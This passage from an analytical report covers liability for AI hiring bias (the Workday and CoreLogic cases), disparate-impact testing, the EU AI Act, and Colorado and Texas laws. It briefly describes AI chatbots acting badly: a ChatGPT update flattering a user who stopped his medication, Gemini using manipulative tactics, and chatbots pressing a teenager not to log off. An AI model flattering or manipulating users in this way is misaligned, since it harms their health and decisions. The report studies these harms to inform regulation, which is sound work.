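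The argument that people make the final decision depends on how often they simply follow the software's recommendations. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in 2025 by having 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. When its recommendations were severely biased by race, participants followed them in up to about 90% of cases.

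### The tenant-screening case against CoreLogic

A similar defence has already succeeded at trial. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked her landlord in Connecticut to let her son Mikhail move in with her, after an accident left him unable to walk or speak. CoreLogic's screening software, CrimSAFE, reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, and the landlord refused. The record was a 2014 shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. Arroyo and a fair housing group sued CoreLogic, arguing partly that screening people by criminal record had a disparate impact on Black and Latino applicants.

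In 2019 a federal judge let the case proceed, using reasoning similar to Lin's. But after hearing the evidence, she ruled in July 2023 that CoreLogic was not liable for housing discrimination, because the landlord had chosen which kinds of records would count and had made the decision. CoreLogic lost only on a separate claim under credit-reporting law, for making it hard for Arroyo to get her son's file. The plaintiffs appealed, and the ruling does not bind other trial judges.

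Workday could lose even though CoreLogic won, because their products work differently. CrimSAFE applied categories that the landlord had selected, which makes it fairly similar to the spreadsheet in Lin's example, while Workday's Candidate Skills Match uses AI to judge how well a person fits a job. But Lin has so far ruled only on allegations, and the CoreLogic case shows that a vendor's role can look smaller once a court has seen how customers set up the product.

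The same screening business, by then called SafeRent, settled a different case in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. Massachusetts tenants had argued that its rental score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who paid with housing vouchers. SafeRent had designed that score itself, so it could less easily blame landlords. It agreed to stop scoring voucher holders unless an outside expert had validated the score.

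### Testing for disparate impact before release

A developer could have tested such a tool before any lawsuit. The danger was public knowledge by 2018, when Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Mobley cited that episode in his complaint.

The developer needs a few thousand applications from people who have agreed to give their sex, race and age. The developer runs these through the tool and counts how many in each group get a favourable rating. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women get one. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.70. Under a guideline that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 (four-fifths) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio would reach 0.80 if 240 women got a favourable rating.

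A low ratio can arise by chance, so the developer also checks for statistical significance. If the tool really passed men and women at the same rate, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. But if only 100 men and 100 women had applied, and 30 and 21 had advanced, the ratio would still be 0.70, and a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in seven. Conversely, pass rates of 50% and 47% give a ratio of 0.94, well above the guideline, but with 100,000 applicants in each group, chance is not a believable explanation for the gap. A developer as large as Workday should therefore worry about gaps even when the ratio meets the four-fifths guideline.

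Even a large and significant gap does not prove that the tool is unlawful. Under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages women if it shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. For example, a fire service may test whether applicants can carry a heavy hose, even though more men will pass. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would have served the employer equally well with a smaller disparity. For a developer, this means comparing several versions of the tool and recording why it chose one.

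The 1978 guideline excludes age discrimination, so it does not formally apply to the largest part of the Workday case. The age law has its own defence, that the employer relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The ratio also works poorly for age, because age has no natural groups. Suppose a tool passes 30% of people under 40, 33% of people between 40 and 59, and 15% of people aged 60 or over. If the oldest group makes up a fifth of the people aged 40 or over, then 29.4% of people aged 40 or over pass, and the ratio is 0.98, even though the oldest group passes at half the rate of people under 40. A developer can calculate the ratio for narrower age bands, and probably should.

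Selection rates can show a gap between groups but not its cause. To look for the cause, the developer can change one detail of an application and run it again, for example by replacing Morehouse with a similar college, changing the graduation year from 1995 to 2015, or adding eight months of medical leave. If the rating changes, the developer knows what to fix. This method only finds problems that someone thought to test for, so it works best alongside selection rates.

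### Why a tool can pass at the developer and fail at the employer

Suppose the developer counts every rating of "fair" or better as a pass, and that 60% of men and 50% of women pass. The women's pass rate is then 0.83 times the men's, which is above the four-fifths threshold. A popular employer then interviews only applicants rated "strong". If scores in both groups follow the usual bell curve, a cut-off that lets through 10% of the men will let through only about 6% of the women, and the ratio falls to roughly 0.62 even though the model hasn't changed. Small differences in average score become proportionally large differences in pass rates when the cut-off is high, and the developer does not control where the employer sets it.

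The applicants may differ as well. A developer might test its tool on recent graduates, while a customer uses it to hire warehouse managers from a pool where many applicants are in their fifties and have not updated their résumés in years. The job criteria also matter. If an employer asks for ten years of continuous experience, software that matches applications to the posting will mark down women who took time off to raise children.

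Workday has argued that the effect of one feature would vary with the make-up of each customer's workforce. This may help it resist a nationwide class action, but it also means that Workday cannot vouch for the tool at every customer based only on its own tests. The obvious remedy is to keep counting after the sale. Workday's contracts prohibit it from looking at applicants' confidential data, but it could build a monthly count by sex, race and age band into the product, so that the employer at least sees the ratio for its own applicants. An employer that switched the count off would need to explain why.

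### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Selection rates don't measure whether the people selected can do the job. A developer that tries to account for this faces two reasonable but incompatible ideas of fairness.

Suppose a job requires a new programming language, and 500 of 1,000 younger applicants know it but only 200 of 1,000 older applicants do. In both age groups, the tool recommends 80% of those who know the language and mistakenly recommends 20% of those who do not, so its error rates are the same for both.

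| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Know the language | 500 | 200 |
| Recommended correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Recommended by mistake | 100 | 160 |
| Share of recommended people who know the language | 80% | 50% |

A recommendation is much less reliable for an older applicant. Recruiters will notice this after a few interviews and may start to distrust recommendations of older applicants, including the 160 who know the language.

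The developer could try to make the recommendations equally reliable for both age groups. If the tool still recommends 160 qualified older applicants, it can then recommend only 40 unqualified ones, so that 80% of its 200 recommendations are correct. But an unqualified older applicant then has a 5% chance of being recommended, compared with 20% for an unqualified younger one.

However well a hiring tool is designed, it usually cannot have both the same error rates and equally reliable recommendations for two groups. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people the tool recommends, and *f* the share of unqualified people it recommends, then the share of recommended people who are qualified is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, this share is higher for the group with the higher *p*. The two groups' shares can be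 equal only if *p* is the same for both or the tool never recommends an unqualified person. Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this result in 2017, in work on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

The developer therefore has to choose a standard and should tell its customers which one. The tool in the table would also fail the four-fifths guideline, since it recommends 320 older applicants for every 500 younger ones, a ratio of 0.64. Since 1991 it has been illegal to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests, so a developer cannot close a gap between men and women by lowering the cut-off for women.

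All of this assumes that the developer knows who is qualified. If the developer judges that by whom employers hired or promoted in the past, and those employers underrated older workers, both measures will reflect the same error.

### What audits of language models have found

Many employers now use general-purpose language models to read résumés. Researchers usually audit these models by giving them résumés that are identical except for the name, and the results conflict.

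In a 2024 study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank documents by similarity and found that the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%. By contrast, David Rozado found in 2025 that chatbots favoured women. He gave 22 of them pairs of equally good résumés for 70 professions, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and they chose the woman about 57% of the time. They also tended to choose whichever résumé came first, so a candidate of either sex could lose a job because of the order in which the résumés were presented.

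In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores than white men. The differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

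Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) may have found part of the reason for the disagreement. The models they tested treated candidates of different races and sexes much alike when given a simple prompt and told not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, its culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Telling the models to avoid bias no longer solved the problem, but altering their internal representations of race and sex reduced the gaps to a few points at most.

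A developer cannot predict from these studies which group its model will favour, so it has to run its own tests, using prompts like those its customers write. Discrimination law protects white men too, and a developer that checked only for bias against women and minorities would miss half of these findings. The studies do not address the main question in the Workday case, because they varied names and not ages, and none tested Workday's tools.

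### The federal retreat and what remains

Lazar credits researchers' early warnings with limiting the harm from discriminatory AI. Government enforcement was another restraint, but the federal government has largely withdrawn it. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC also deleted the guidance on AI and hiring that it had cited in support of Mobley. That September the EEOC told its staff to close all open disparate impact complaints.

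A president cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the age law in 2005, so workers can still sue. They now have to pay for the experts and obtain the data themselves, which few can do over one lost job. Lin's decision on the proposed classes therefore matters more than it would have when the EEOC might have brought such a case itself. The retreat could also weaken the law indirectly. When Lin ruled that applicants can sue over age, she gave some weight to the EEOC's longstanding view that they can, and the agency could change that view.

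Plaintiffs are also suing under other laws. HR Dive describes a California suit against Eightfold AI, which allegedly gathered information about applicants from unverified sources, without their consent, to rank their "likelihood of success". Such a claim is about secrecy and accuracy, so plaintiffs don't have to prove a disparity. The only claim that succeeded at the CoreLogic trial was of this kind.

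Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Under California rules in force since October 2025, a company that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent, and employers must keep records of automated decisions for four years. A court may also consider whether anyone tested the system for bias, so companies can no longer assume that they are safer not testing. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and Colorado has passed a broader law on high-stakes AI. In Connecticut, employers have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

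New York City goes furthest in requiring a test. Employers there may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year, and they must publish the selection ratios. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, but state auditors found in December 2025 that the city was enforcing the law poorly. Employers do not have to withdraw a tool with a bad ratio. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer could comply fully without learning how the tool treats people over 40.

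## Foreseeable harm in statute: the EU AI Act, Colorado and Texas

New York City makes employers audit their hiring software but lets them keep using a tool that does badly in the audit. The European Union, Colorado and Texas have taken very different approaches to the broader question of how much a developer must foresee. The EU requires developers of some systems to look for reasonably foreseeable harm before release. Colorado passed a law imposing a similar duty for discrimination in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Texas penalises discrimination through AI only if it is intentional.

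### What counts as foreseeable misuse in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess borrowers or mark exams. These requirements fall mainly on the provider, the Act's term for a developer that markets a system under its own name.

A provider sets its system's intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside this purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The test is how people are likely to behave, whatever the provider has allowed. If the instructions for a hiring tool tell recruiters to read every application, the provider should still expect some to read only the ten that the tool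 ranks highest.

This definition would make it harder for a developer to rely on its terms of use, as OpenAI has done in the *Raine* case. But the risk-management duties that use the definition cover only high-risk systems, and general-purpose chatbots and companion apps usually aren't high-risk.

### Risk management for a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs, and trained it on records of people whom employers had promoted. The European Commission's page on *Article 9* lists four steps that the company must take and keep repeating for as long as the product is in use.

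The company starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the tool as intended. It has been public since 2018 that Amazon's résumé-screening tool penalized women, so the company ought to suspect that its own tool might also score women lower, for instance because many mothers have gaps in their employment.

Next it estimates how serious the risks are, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. It might run 2,000 old applications through the tool and find that the tool recommends 36% of the men and 27% of the women. It would also consider what would happen if an employer used the scores to decide whom to lay off, a use the tool was never designed for.

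Once the tool is on the market, the company must evaluate any further risks that its monitoring reveals. For example, customers might report that the tool gives low scores to army veterans because it doesn't recognise military job titles.

The last step is to address the risks. Under the Act, redesign takes priority over warnings, so if the company can feasibly stop the tool from penalising employment gaps, a note in the manual is not enough. The literal wording of this step covers only the risks of intended use, but the European Commission's page on *Recital 65* also refers to measures against foreseeable misuse. The recital encourages providers to retrain a system to prevent such misuse but does not require it.

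Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If an employer refuses to interview women however the system ranks them, the provider has not broken the Act.

The company must also test the tool before release against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. The Act gives no figure for an acceptable disparity, so a company could choose a threshold it is sure to meet. European technical standards were supposed to make this harder, but they are late.

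Testing for bias also requires data about race, disability or religion, which EU privacy law mostly forbids companies to process. Since July 2026, EU law has allowed developers and users of any AI system to process such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would be enough. They must delete the data afterwards. The article that permits this "does not create any obligation" to test.

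### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on tools for non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 | New in 2026 |
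| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect unless its developer later makes significant changes to the design. The maker of the warehouse tool therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

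### A ban on manipulation with four conditions

Article 5 bans certain kinds of manipulation by any AI system, including a companion app. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, breaks the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
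3. The techniques have "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Because an effect is enough, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret the word "purposefully", which seems to require intent, to include techniques that objectively aim to control someone's behaviour, whatever their maker intended. This matters for sycophancy, which developers mostly produce by accident.

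The ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows how hard the conditions are to meet. If the chatbot praised a user for stopping his medication and he then stayed off it, the harm was significant. A regulator would still have to show that praise is a manipulative technique rather than bad advice, and that the user would otherwise have resumed his medication. Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that the two points would need separate evidence, since the number of manipulative tactics Gemini used did not predict how far people changed their minds.

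A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. A chatbot that begs a 15-year-old not to log off might well fall under it. The ban is harder to apply if the user is a lonely 40-year-old man, because it does not list loneliness as a source of vulnerability.

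Critics consider the bans too narrow for these reasons. Defenders usually reply that a broader ban would cover ordinary advertising, much of which also appeals to people's feelings, and that an offence carrying the Act's highest fines should be precisely defined. But the narrow wording leaves milder and more common manipulation to consumer law.

### The code of practice for large models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

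For each risk, the developer gathers evidence, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with risk levels it defined beforehand. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not release the model until it has reduced the risk. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its own safety framework about three months before it signed the code, but as a signatory it still has to assess manipulation for the European market. Google and Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

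The code defines harmful manipulation as targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, which fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot manipulating a teenager. A companion app could therefore do a lot of harm to individuals without its developer having to treat it as a systemic risk, unless regulators consider the individual cases together.

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final version dropped it from the risks that every signatory must assess. One defense is that discrimination depends on how a deployer uses the model, which the high-risk rules address, but those rules will not apply for another year.

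### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators fine developers but does not compensate anyone. The new Product Liability Directive partly fills this gap for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law.

The directive applies strict product liability to software, including AI systems. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including predictable misuse by groups such as children. Parents whose child died after months of conversations with a chatbot could therefore sue without having to prove negligence.

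The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. This is a demanding test of foresight, because a company cannot rely on its own ignorance if a researcher elsewhere could have found the problem. The defence would surely fail for sycophancy, because Anthropic had a test for it in 2022.

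The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Discrimination alone does not qualify, so a woman cannot claim under it just because the warehouse tool ranked her too low. The Commission proposed a companion law on AI liability that would have made some discrimination claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Colorado's duty of care, and what replaced it

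Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) came closer than any other American statute to imposing a general duty to foresee discrimination. It required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined such discrimination as any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of their race, age, sex, disability or another protected characteristic.

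Colorado's duty on developers covered only the "intended and contracted uses" of a system. A developer had to consider how its hiring tool would treat women who applied for jobs, but not what would happen if an employer used the tool for something else. In this respect, Colorado required less foresight than the EU, whose rules also cover misuse.

If the state's attorney general sued a developer that had followed the law's rules on documentation and disclosure, the court would presume that the developer had used reasonable care. Those rules required the developer to tell its customers how it had tested for discrimination before the sale, what data it had used, and which risks remained, and to publish a summary on its website. If it discovered that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and its known customers.

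The presumption rewarded paperwork, so a company could have qualified with a thorough account of a poor test. But it also gave developers a reason to test, because a company that had not tested would have had nothing to write under that heading. This would have weakened the incentive to stay ignorant that Rane describes. The 90-day rule partly undercut this reason to test, since a developer had to report only what it found.

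No developer ever had to comply with Colorado's original law. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that xAI challenged the law in court and that a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May. The original law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, 2026).

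Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's own delay. In a December 2025 executive order, the administration had complained that Colorado's law might force AI models to produce "false results" to avoid a disparate impact. Colorado's definition covered only *unlawful* impact, so an accurate test of something the job requires would normally have been allowed. The worry would be fair about a rule that demanded equal outcomes.

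According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Developers must still tell customers about a tool's intended uses, its "known harmful or inappropriate uses" and its "known limitations", but the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" no longer appears in this list. A developer that has never tested its tool for bias may therefore have no known bias to disclose.

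The new law is stricter in that it confirms that developers, as well as employers, can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when their tools materially influence a decision. The court must divide the fault between them, and a developer can't use its contract to make the employer pay the developer's share. Workday has spent nearly four years disputing whether a software vendor can be liable, a question Colorado has largely answered for its own law. Colorado has thus removed most of a developer's responsibility to anticipate harm but kept its liability for harm that has already happened.

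This liability applies only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended, marketed or configured it. A developer can therefore protect itself by describing its product narrowly, for example as a way to organise applications rather than to choose between them. The law also exempts chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. It is unclear whether a recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot anyway counts as intending it for such decisions.

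Enforcement of the new duties looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce them, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for the work.

### Texas and the requirement of intent

The governor of Texas signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* in June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent.

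The Texas act's wording on disparate impact concerns only what proves a violation of that act. Littler's *Texas Joins Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* goes further, saying that the act eliminates disparate impact as a theory of discrimination for AI. Workers in Texas can still bring disparate impact claims against employers under federal and state employment law. A large disparity could also support a case under the new act if there were other evidence, such as an email from a manager who wanted fewer older applicants.

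The Texas provision on intentional discrimination adds little because such discrimination was already illegal in the state, as Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out. The original bill would have gone much further by requiring employers to conduct impact assessments to find and reduce bias, according to Mondaq's *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

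Some provisions make more sense for a law about unintended harm. The court presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, and a company is not liable if it discovers a violation through its own testing. The testing provision would be an excellent incentive in such a law, but it is hard to see how a company could discover its own intent to discriminate through testing.

The act's rule on manipulation also requires intent. It forbids developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide, violence or crime. Nobody has suggested that Character Technologies or OpenAI wanted their users to die, so the act would not cover the conduct in those lawsuits. It also prohibits developing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Grok has many other uses, so xAI would not have violated this rule in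 January 2026. The EU's new ban on such tools does not require that intent.

A law that prohibits only intentional discrimination will miss most of the discrimination that AI is likely to cause, because software has no motives and developers seldom want to exclude women or older people. An intent standard is easier for a small developer to meet, however, since the developer knows its own intentions but can't be sure that its tool treats every group equally for every customer. Legislators may also fear that a standard based on effects would lead companies to quietly adjust scores to avoid lawsuits.

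### One untested tool under each law

Suppose the maker of the warehouse tool never ran the test. Nobody at the company wants to exclude women, but the tool recommends 36% of the men and 27% of equally qualified women because it penalises employment gaps. A few days of testing would have shown this.

| Law | Has the developer broken it? | What can a rejected woman do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, by failing to look for a foreseeable risk | Complain to a regulator, and seek compensation under national equality law |
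| Colorado's 2024 act, never in force | Probably, by failing to use reasonable care | Complain to the attorney general |
| Colorado's 2026 act, from January 2027 | Probably not, if it disclosed everything it knew | Sue under existing discrimination law, where the developer may share the fault |
| Texas's act | No | Sue the employer under existing law |

In the EU, the developer could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The woman would probably have to seek compensation from the employer, which may know less than the developer about why she got a low score.

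If a customer reports the gap and the developer keeps selling the tool unchanged, the gap is now a known limitation under Colorado's new law, and the developer has to disclose it. In Texas, the developer may still not be breaking the law, because knowing about a disparity differs from intending it. Judge Lin drew the same distinction when she dismissed the intentional discrimination claims against Workday.

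### Loopholes and self-assessment

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology law at Oxford, criticizes the EU's approach in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024). She objects that most providers of high-risk systems certify their own compliance, that private standards bodies will decide what the vague requirements mean, and that providers can exempt a listed system by judging that it poses no significant risk. She also thinks the liability rules neglect harms such as discrimination and financial loss.

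A provider can't use the exemption if its system profiles people, which includes ranking job applicants by their personal data. The 2026 amendments also let the Commission's AI Office inspect the premises of companies it supervises and order them to give it access to their AI systems.

The objection to self-certification is harder to answer, because the provider chooses the test, runs it and decides whether the result is good enough. An outside audit would be more credible, though New York's experience suggests that audits achieve little if nobody checks whether companies carry them out. Wachter is also right about discrimination, which the final Product Liability Directive does not cover.

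### AI agents and intended purpose

The AI Act assumes that a provider can state what its system is for. This assumption suits a tool that ranks warehouse supervisors but fits an AI agent poorly. An agent told to "fill this vacancy" can search for candidates, rank them and write to the best five, even though its developer never designed it for recruitment.

Under the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A small employer could become a provider this way without realising it. Under the amended rules, the original developer must then provide documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might therefore leave the duty to foresee discrimination with the party least able to fulfil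 it.

In the EU AI Act's defence, its definition of foreseeable misuse already includes interaction with other AI systems, and its duties for large general-purpose models do not depend on a stated purpose. Legislators could make the Act fit agents better by requiring developers to test each agent on the high-risk tasks its users most often give it. Developers usually have the records to identify these tasks.

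### The cost of complying

The Commission estimated in 2021 that the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that a small business could pay up to €400,000. Most of the difference comes from the quality management system, a set of company-wide procedures that costs far more to create than to extend. A medical software company probably has one already, but a start-up would probably have to create one.

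The cost also falls more heavily on small companies. If the maker of the warehouse tool handles four million applications, €400,000 comes to ten cents for each. A start-up that handles 20,000 would pay €20 for each, which might well be more than it charges. The 2026 amendments simplify documentation and lower the maximum fines for smaller companies, but a strict law can still protect the largest developers from competition.

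But parts of a law can be worth keeping even when its total cost is high. Testing the tool for a gap in results between men and women costs much less than setting up a quality management system, and it does more to protect applicants. Colorado could have kept a duty to test while dropping much of the paperwork.

### Is "foreseeable" too vague?

The AI Act does not specify how many kinds of misuse a developer must consider or how unlikely a risk must be before the developer can ignore it. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for applying the requirements in proportion to the risk. Such criteria are needed because two careful companies could otherwise read Article 9 and do very different amounts of work.

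Courts have applied equally vague words in negligence cases for more than a century, making them more precise case by case. A fixed list of risks would be clearer, but it would be out of date within a year, and developers could ignore anything missing from it. It seems best for regulators to publish a list of harms that every developer in a field must test for, and to keep the general duty for the rest. The list for hiring tools would include discrimination by sex, race, age and disability.

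An intent standard is also unclear in practice. Everyone understands what it forbids, but proving a violation requires evidence of what people in the company wanted, and a careful company will not write that down. This makes intent much harder to establish than a disparity in outcomes, which can be measured.

### Voluntary guidance and commitments in the United States

The federal government has mostly relied on advice and promises. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It recommends that developers identify who might misuse a planned model and how, measure the risk, delay release until they can manage the risk, and watch for misuse afterwards. Its examples of misuse include weapons, cyberattacks, deception and sexual images of real people.

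The draft left out discrimination. This is consistent, because most discrimination comes from using a system as intended, but a developer could follow every recommendation and never compare how its model treats men and women. NIST covers bias in its separate risk management framework, but in July 2025 the Trump administration told it to remove that framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. This could also affect Texas, where companies that follow the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI can use findings from an internal review as a defence.

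On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. If the standards omit manipulation and discrimination, an auditor could approve a developer that has tested for neither.

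## How well predicted harms match recorded ones

Comparing the harms developers wrote down with the harms people later reported can help show how much developers can foresee. Researchers have done this on a large scale with the notes developers publish with their models and the reports companies file for investors. They found wide gaps in both, but not every gap is a sign of poor foresight.

### What developers write in model cards

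A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses and limitations. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed the 461,181 cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, in July 2024. Only 64,116 of them (14%) had a section on risks, compared with 17% of cards in October 2022. Of the risk sections from 2024, 96% were exact copies of others. In nearly 53,000 cases the developer had left the standard template in place. After the copies were removed, the remaining 2,672 cards contained 2,863 distinct risks.

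Rao and colleagues then sorted the developers' risks into categories from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks that researchers had named in 43 earlier frameworks. In the same way, they sorted 869 incidents recorded by January 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports.

| Kind of harm | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
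|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use, including fraud and manipulation | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly wrote about problems they could see while building the model. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they mentioned and 27% of the incidents, while system failures and limitations made up 37% and 24%. Developers were right to worry about these two categories, which cover half of the incidents. But they rarely mentioned malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents, nearly four times the share of mentioned risks that involved malicious use of any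 kind. In the card for one video model, developers correctly warned that it "outputs realistic faces", but this would not have helped anyone foresee the deepfake videos that swindlers used to cheat immigrants in Canada.

Rao and colleagues suggest that developers overlook such harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour. This explains only part of the gap, because fraudsters are fairly predictable. OpenAI listed phishing and impersonation among the likely misuses of GPT-2 in 2019.

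Many of the developers in this study are individuals who have adapted somebody else's model, and most are not companies like OpenAI. Some of their models would be of little use for fraud. A developer who adds ten technical faults to a list lowers fraud's share of it, so a low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the developer forgot about fraud. The cards are more than two years old, so they predate the AI agents that now send emails and make purchases for their users.

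### What companies tell investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must describe their important risks in regular filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors can sue over misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether companies had disclosed a type of harm in these filings before their AI caused it. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. A language model labelled the incidents and filings using a list of 24 types of risk.

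For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed reports both before and after. In half of these cases (950), it never disclosed the type of risk behind the incident. It disclosed the risk both before and after the incident in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven.

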